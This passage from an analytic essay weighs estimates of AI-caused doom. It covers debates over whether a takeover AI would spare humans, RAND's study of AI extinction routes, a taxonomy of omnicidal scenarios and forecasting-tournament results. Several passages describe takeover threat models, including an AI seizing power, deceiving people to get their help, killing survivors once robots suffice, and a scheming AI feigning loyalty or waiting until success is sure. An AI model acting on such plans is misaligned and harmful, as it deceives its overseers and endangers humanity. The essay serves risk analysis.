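Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would not have a reason to keep people alive just because doing so took few resources. Eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, a trivial amount for a machine that can harvest a star's energy. But the machine would spare that power only if it preferred living people to everything else it could do with it. People also leave many easy things undone: hardly anyone keeps a pile of exactly 41 stones at home, and most people don't feed the nearest anthill.

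In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader argued that an AI might care slightly about people and still always choose one more galaxy over keeping them alive. Similarly, someone who thinks a peach is worth five dollars and an apple five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt agreed that some AI systems would reason like this, but others might respect the wishes of creatures that already exist, as people often do. He thinks that even someone who tries to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

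Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that any concern an AI had for people would be distorted. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they compare such an AI to a conservationist who loves nature but would happily remove its parasites. An AI that liked having humans around might alter them to suit its other tastes, or store their minds on a computer and leave them there. Soares doesn't count an improved copy of humanity as survival. Greenblatt wouldn't always count it either, because he treats a change to someone's mind as death if that person would consider it as bad as dying. But he does count people as alive if they agree to continue as digital copies. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they define death differently.

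Estimates also depend on how likely AI is to have the right kind of concern for people. A takeover would be evidence against such concern, because if AI has seized power against its developers' wishes, their attempts to make it care about people have probably failed. For this reason, one reader of Redwood Research's post put the chance of even slight concern, from any source, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If everyone dies whenever that concern is missing, extinction is at least 85 percent likely after a takeover. Combined with a 90 percent chance of takeover, that would put the strict estimate at about 77 percent or more.

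Greenblatt later became "a bit less optimistic" and raised his figure for extinction from industry from 15 to about 25 percent, partly because he was unsure what should count as extinction. If his other figures stayed the same, the total would be a little over 30 percent, far below what an estimate above 75 percent requires. The argument about stones and anthills refutes the claim that an AI would spare people merely because doing so would take few of its resources. It doesn't show that an AI is unlikely to have a motive to spare them, since some people keep odd collections and feed birds. Soares accepts some of this. He told Christiano that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and that he hadn't thought much about which was likelier.

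### Whether AI could manage it

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in 2025 whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change.

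RAND's 2025 report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched every warhead in the world. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would also leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to continue the species. But the report could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or a deliberate effort to heat the planet. Either would be extremely difficult, because the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after society collapsed.

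Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. This is compatible with the argument that people would die as a side effect of industry, because the two claims concern different stages. RAND studied an AI that attacks a civilisation still able to resist, while Greenblatt's industrial scenario begins after the AI has won and built an economy far larger than ours. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, raised a related objection to the RAND study, arguing that an AI that had permanently taken control could hunt down isolated survivors over centuries if it wanted to.

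The study is therefore good evidence against a quick extinction caused by an AI that still depends on human society. It is much weaker evidence about the centuries after a takeover, when the AI's motives would matter more than its abilities. The study's last requirement would give people some protection at first, because an AI that needed them to run power stations and repair machines would have a practical reason to keep many of them alive until robots could do the work.

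### Extinction without a takeover

AI could also help cause extinction without taking over. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill everyone.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work and politics by legal means, farmland goes to other uses, and people starve |
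| States | Automated defences react to one another until a border clash becomes a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company resorts to biological weapons |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity gone plans an attack with AI's help |
| AI | AI systems seize power, keep the survivors comfortable for a time, and kill them once machines can run the economy alone |

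A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first one it fits, so the categories cover every case without overlapping. If someone means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman still call it intentional. They give no probabilities, and some of the events they include would kill almost everyone without causing extinction. The word "survivors" can mislead, because people can live through a takeover in comfort and still die of it later, as in their last scenario.

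Extinction without a takeover matters most for very high estimates. Critch's estimate of 85 percent over about 25 years consists of 35 points for extinction after a loss of control and 50 for extinction through an economy that stops serving people, without a loss-of-control event. Someone can therefore put extinction above 75 percent without expecting a takeover to be likely or always fatal, but they then have to show that gradual disempowerment would usually end in extinction.

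### If permanent disempowerment counts as doom

The broad reading counts a permanent AI takeover as doom even if people survive, so it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction given takeover. Shlegeris's figures then give about 35 percent instead of 9, provided that people never regain control. Someone who thinks a permanent takeover is 80 percent likely therefore has a p(doom) of at least 80 percent. If that person accepts Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given takeover, the risk from takeover is 20 percent on the strict reading, which counts only extinction.

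*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats human survival without power as plausible, since keeping people alive would take so few resources for an AI that was even slightly aligned with them. Greenblatt thinks such a future would still be much worse than one that people controlled. He also thinks that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 percent shouldn't much affect what anyone does about AI. Similarly, Soares gives the question little attention because he cares most about what humanity could have made of the universe.

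A reader of his essay objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. For them, "everyone dies" and "AI takes over" are very different warnings. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's figure but uses their own estimate of the chance of AI takeover as the chance that AI kills everyone overstates the risk of extinction fourfold.

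## Whether anyone can justify a figure this high

Some critics think no p(doom) deserves much trust, whether it is 2 percent or 90, because all such estimates concern something that has never happened. They argue that even if everyone agreed on what "doom" means, nobody would have a sound way to arrive at the number.

### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or pointing to a good record of other forecasts. Insurers, for example, count accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to end humanity, but they can estimate how often one occurs because they know of thousands of small impacts and understand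 the physics well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar events to count for AI and no comparable theory. That leaves forecasters' records. A good record on elections would not justify believing a forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, and it may not make the same forecaster's estimates of AI risk reliable either.

Even a large exaggeration of a small risk would be nearly impossible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. This matters when choosing between 1 percent and one in a million, but much less when choosing between 25 and 75 percent, because about ten comparable events would usually be enough to show which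 was closer. The difficulty with high estimates is that no comparable events exist.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks averaging many hunches only produces another one. Her own article shows how easily such figures change as people repeat them. She correctly quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but then restates this as "by 2030". People also disagree about what counts as a high number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

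Even an accurate number could be of little use. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) retells a story about a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The company didn't ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped it choose what to build. Similarly, someone who hears "80 percent" doesn't learn whether to prepare for a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control or an engineered disease.

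One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no baseline that leaves out prevention. People can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much a defence would help. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent doom, and few people state that guess.

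### Deciding without a number

People who refuse to give a number still have to decide what to do. Suppose a safety measure would mean giving up 1 percent of everything people value and would halve the chance of extinction. The measure is worth adopting if the chance without it is above 2 percent. A government that believes the measure would work and still rejects it is acting as though the chance were below 2 percent.

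*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting beliefs about AI into numbers, partly because others can then check who predicts its progress well. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, is harsher and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence arrives, so even an unprecedented event can have one.

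Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can explain, though they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They want policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader answered that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

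The reader's point is sound, but it doesn't support a high estimate. Someone who says the probability is above 75 percent has ruled out every lower figure and needs evidence for doing so.

### What it takes to cross 75 percent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how strong that evidence must be. The calculation is simplest with odds. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, and 75 percent means 3 to 1. Moving from 25 to 75 percent therefore multiplies the odds by nine, which takes evidence nine times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not. Two independent pieces of evidence, each three times more likely if extinction is coming, would be enough. Someone who starts at 5 percent, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, needs a factor of 57 to reach 75 percent. Going from 75 percent to Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent takes a further factor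 of 333.

Twenty-five percent is a reasonable starting point because it was the median estimate among the specialists at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Much has happened since that they could not have taken into account. The probabilities in the table are invented but plausible.

| Evidence from 2026 | Chance of seeing it if doom is coming | Chance if it is not | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
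| AI agents break into outside companies' systems | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| No binding federal limits five months later | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| AI roughly doubles the pace of progress at a leading company | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Some alignment training carries over to new situations | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |

If the four observations are independent, their factors multiply to 2.4, which raises a probability of 25 percent to about 44. Other people would choose other numbers, but observations like these are unlikely to multiply the odds by nine, as reaching 75 percent would require, because many people who expect humanity to survive also expected misbehaving agents and slow governments. The break-in would count for much more if moderates had been sure that nothing like it could happen. Christiano recently changed his mind by a similar amount, raising his estimate of the chance of takeover within a year from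 4 to about 10 percent, which multiplied his odds by 2.7.

Friendly behaviour by present models may not change the odds much in either direction. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, a 2023 interview, Karnofsky compares developers to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who made the most loving speeches. If a scheming AI is as likely to make such a speech as an honest one, the Bayes factor is one, and the speech should not change the odds.

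So the pessimists' case depends mostly on an argument that present methods can't give a superintelligence safe aims and that humanity gets only one try. An argument can raise people's estimates only as far as they trust it. Suppose doom is 95 percent likely if the argument is sound and 25 percent likely if it isn't. Someone would then have to be more than about 71 percent sure that the argument is sound to put the total above 75 percent. Karnofsky wrote in *Success without dignity* that he could imagine being about 70 percent confident of Soares's view that AI is dangerous by default, if he had done a lot more thinking. In this example, 70 percent confidence gives a total of 74 percent.

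The analogy with evolution and the gap between testing and real use both support the pessimists' argument. But specialists at the summit had known about both for years, so anyone who raises the summit's 25 percent figure because of them is counting them twice. To get from 25 percent to 75, a pessimist has to claim that most other specialists understood these points and still gave them far too little weight.

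### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The most careful attempt to get good numbers from people who disagree was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams. The organisers paid prizes for good explanations. Since nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, they scored long-range forecasts partly by how well each participant predicted the others' forecasts.

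The institute's summary of the AI forecasts, written with Rose Hadshar, gives the medians below. Extinction here means a human population under 5,000, and a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
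| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that three-quarters of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or less. According to Shendruk, the highest answers in nearly every group reached about 75 percent, so a few participants were close to that threshold, but neither group as a whole was near it.

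Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with payments for persuading others, did not substantially change either side's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

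The format may also help explain why neither side persuaded the other. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained of hasty notes, teammates they knew only by username and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists who signed up were also not typical of their fields, since 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meeting. The pessimists' failure to persuade the sceptics is weak evidence against the pessimists' arguments, because the sceptics failed to persuade them too.

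### What the scores show

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and specialists 24.6 percent.

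This is a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates, which depended partly on AGI being far away. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. So correcting the mistake about speed might multiply these estimates by three or four. Going from 1 percent to 75 percent means multiplying the odds by almost 300. For 75 percent to be right, the superforecasters would also have to be very wrong about what happens once AGI exists, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

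The scores don't show which group to trust on extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much progress in green technology. The specialists did better on AI, but the four benchmark results aren't separate tests because they largely reflect a single trend. The institute also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

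Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to get around the lack of feedback by having AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. These systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Small disasters happen often enough to check the forecasts, and they might reveal something about large ones, as small asteroids do about large asteroids. But a scheming AI, unlike an asteroid, might wait until it was sure of success. If it did, years with few small disasters would be poor evidence that a large one was unlikely.

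### Confidence without a precedent

Karnofsky had little sympathy for near-term takeover odds below 10 percent or above 90. He explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody knows how an AI trained to please people will behave in circumstances unlike its training, and he saw overconfidence on both sides. He thought that training AI on whatever looks good to people "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously", and was surprised how few people believed both. His limits count against Yudkowsky's 95 percent and Yampolskiy's 99.9, but not against Critch's 85.

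The pessimists answer that a sound argument can justify confidence about something that has never happened, and history supports them. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb without ever having detonated one of that design, because its physicists were so sure it would work. But those physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear fission. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory, which MIRI treats as a reason to expect failure.

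People who know little about a problem can still be justified in expecting failure if success requires something very specific. A burglar with one guess at a six-digit code will almost certainly fail, even if nobody has ever tried to open that safe. The burglar's chances are much better if thousands of codes work, or if someone has revealed most of the digits. The pessimists' confidence therefore depends on how narrow the range of safe aims is and how far training steers an AI towards it. Specialists already disagree about both questions, so the appeal to sound argument does not help resolve the dispute.

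A reader commenting on *Success without dignity* thought that history supported at least moderate pessimism. The people who introduced social media and processed food showed little foresight about the long-term effects, and societies have been slow to repair the damage, so handling superintelligence well would break with that record. But the reader gave much more weight to arguments about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI will improve, and doubted that any researcher yet knows enough to be very confident about either.

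Someone who puts the probability at 90 percent also has to decide how much weight to give equally informed people who put it at 25. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 57.5 percent. To stay above 75, the pessimist has to put about 77 percent of the weight on their own estimate. That can be reasonable for someone who has found a specific mistake in the others' reasoning. It is harder to defend if each side has heard the other's case many times and thinks the other has misjudged the same few questions.

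### Whether the number changes what to do

People with very different estimates of p(doom) often have similar priorities. The tournament's specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. People whose estimates are 20 and 90 percent have even less reason to disagree about priorities. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk would lower a 20 percent chance of doom by 2 points and a 90 percent chance by 9, and either reduction would justify an enormous effort.

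The choice between a halt and many partial measures is different, because it depends on how much someone expects the partial measures to help. Karnofsky contrasts people who think humanity is lost without a miracle, and so want to buy time and find brilliant new ideas, with people like himself who think every little bit helps. Suppose a campaigner can either raise the chance of a lasting halt by 5 percentage points or work on better testing, security and monitoring, and that a halt would remove all of the risk. The moderate expects the partial measures to remove 30 percent of the risk, and the pessimist expects them to remove 2 percent.

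| Use of the campaigner's time | Reduction in risk for a moderate at 20% | Reduction for a pessimist at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for a halt | 1 point | 4.5 points |
| Partial measures | 6 points | 1.8 points |

The moderate should work on partial measures and the pessimist should campaign for a halt because they disagree about how much partial measures would help, not because their p(doom) differs. If the pessimist, at 90 percent, also expected partial measures to remove 30 percent of the risk, those measures would lower p(doom) by 27 percentage points, and both people should work on them. A campaigner deciding what to do learns more from someone's reasons for a 90 percent estimate than from the figure itself.

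The size of the figure matters more to a government weighing a halt against its costs. With the values used earlier for two rival governments, each prefers a halt on both sides to winning the race once it puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence above 40 percent. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent would rather win, while one that puts it at 45 or 90 percent would rather both sides stop. On those values, a government at 45 percent doesn't need to know whether the true figure is above 75 to decide which outcome it prefers.
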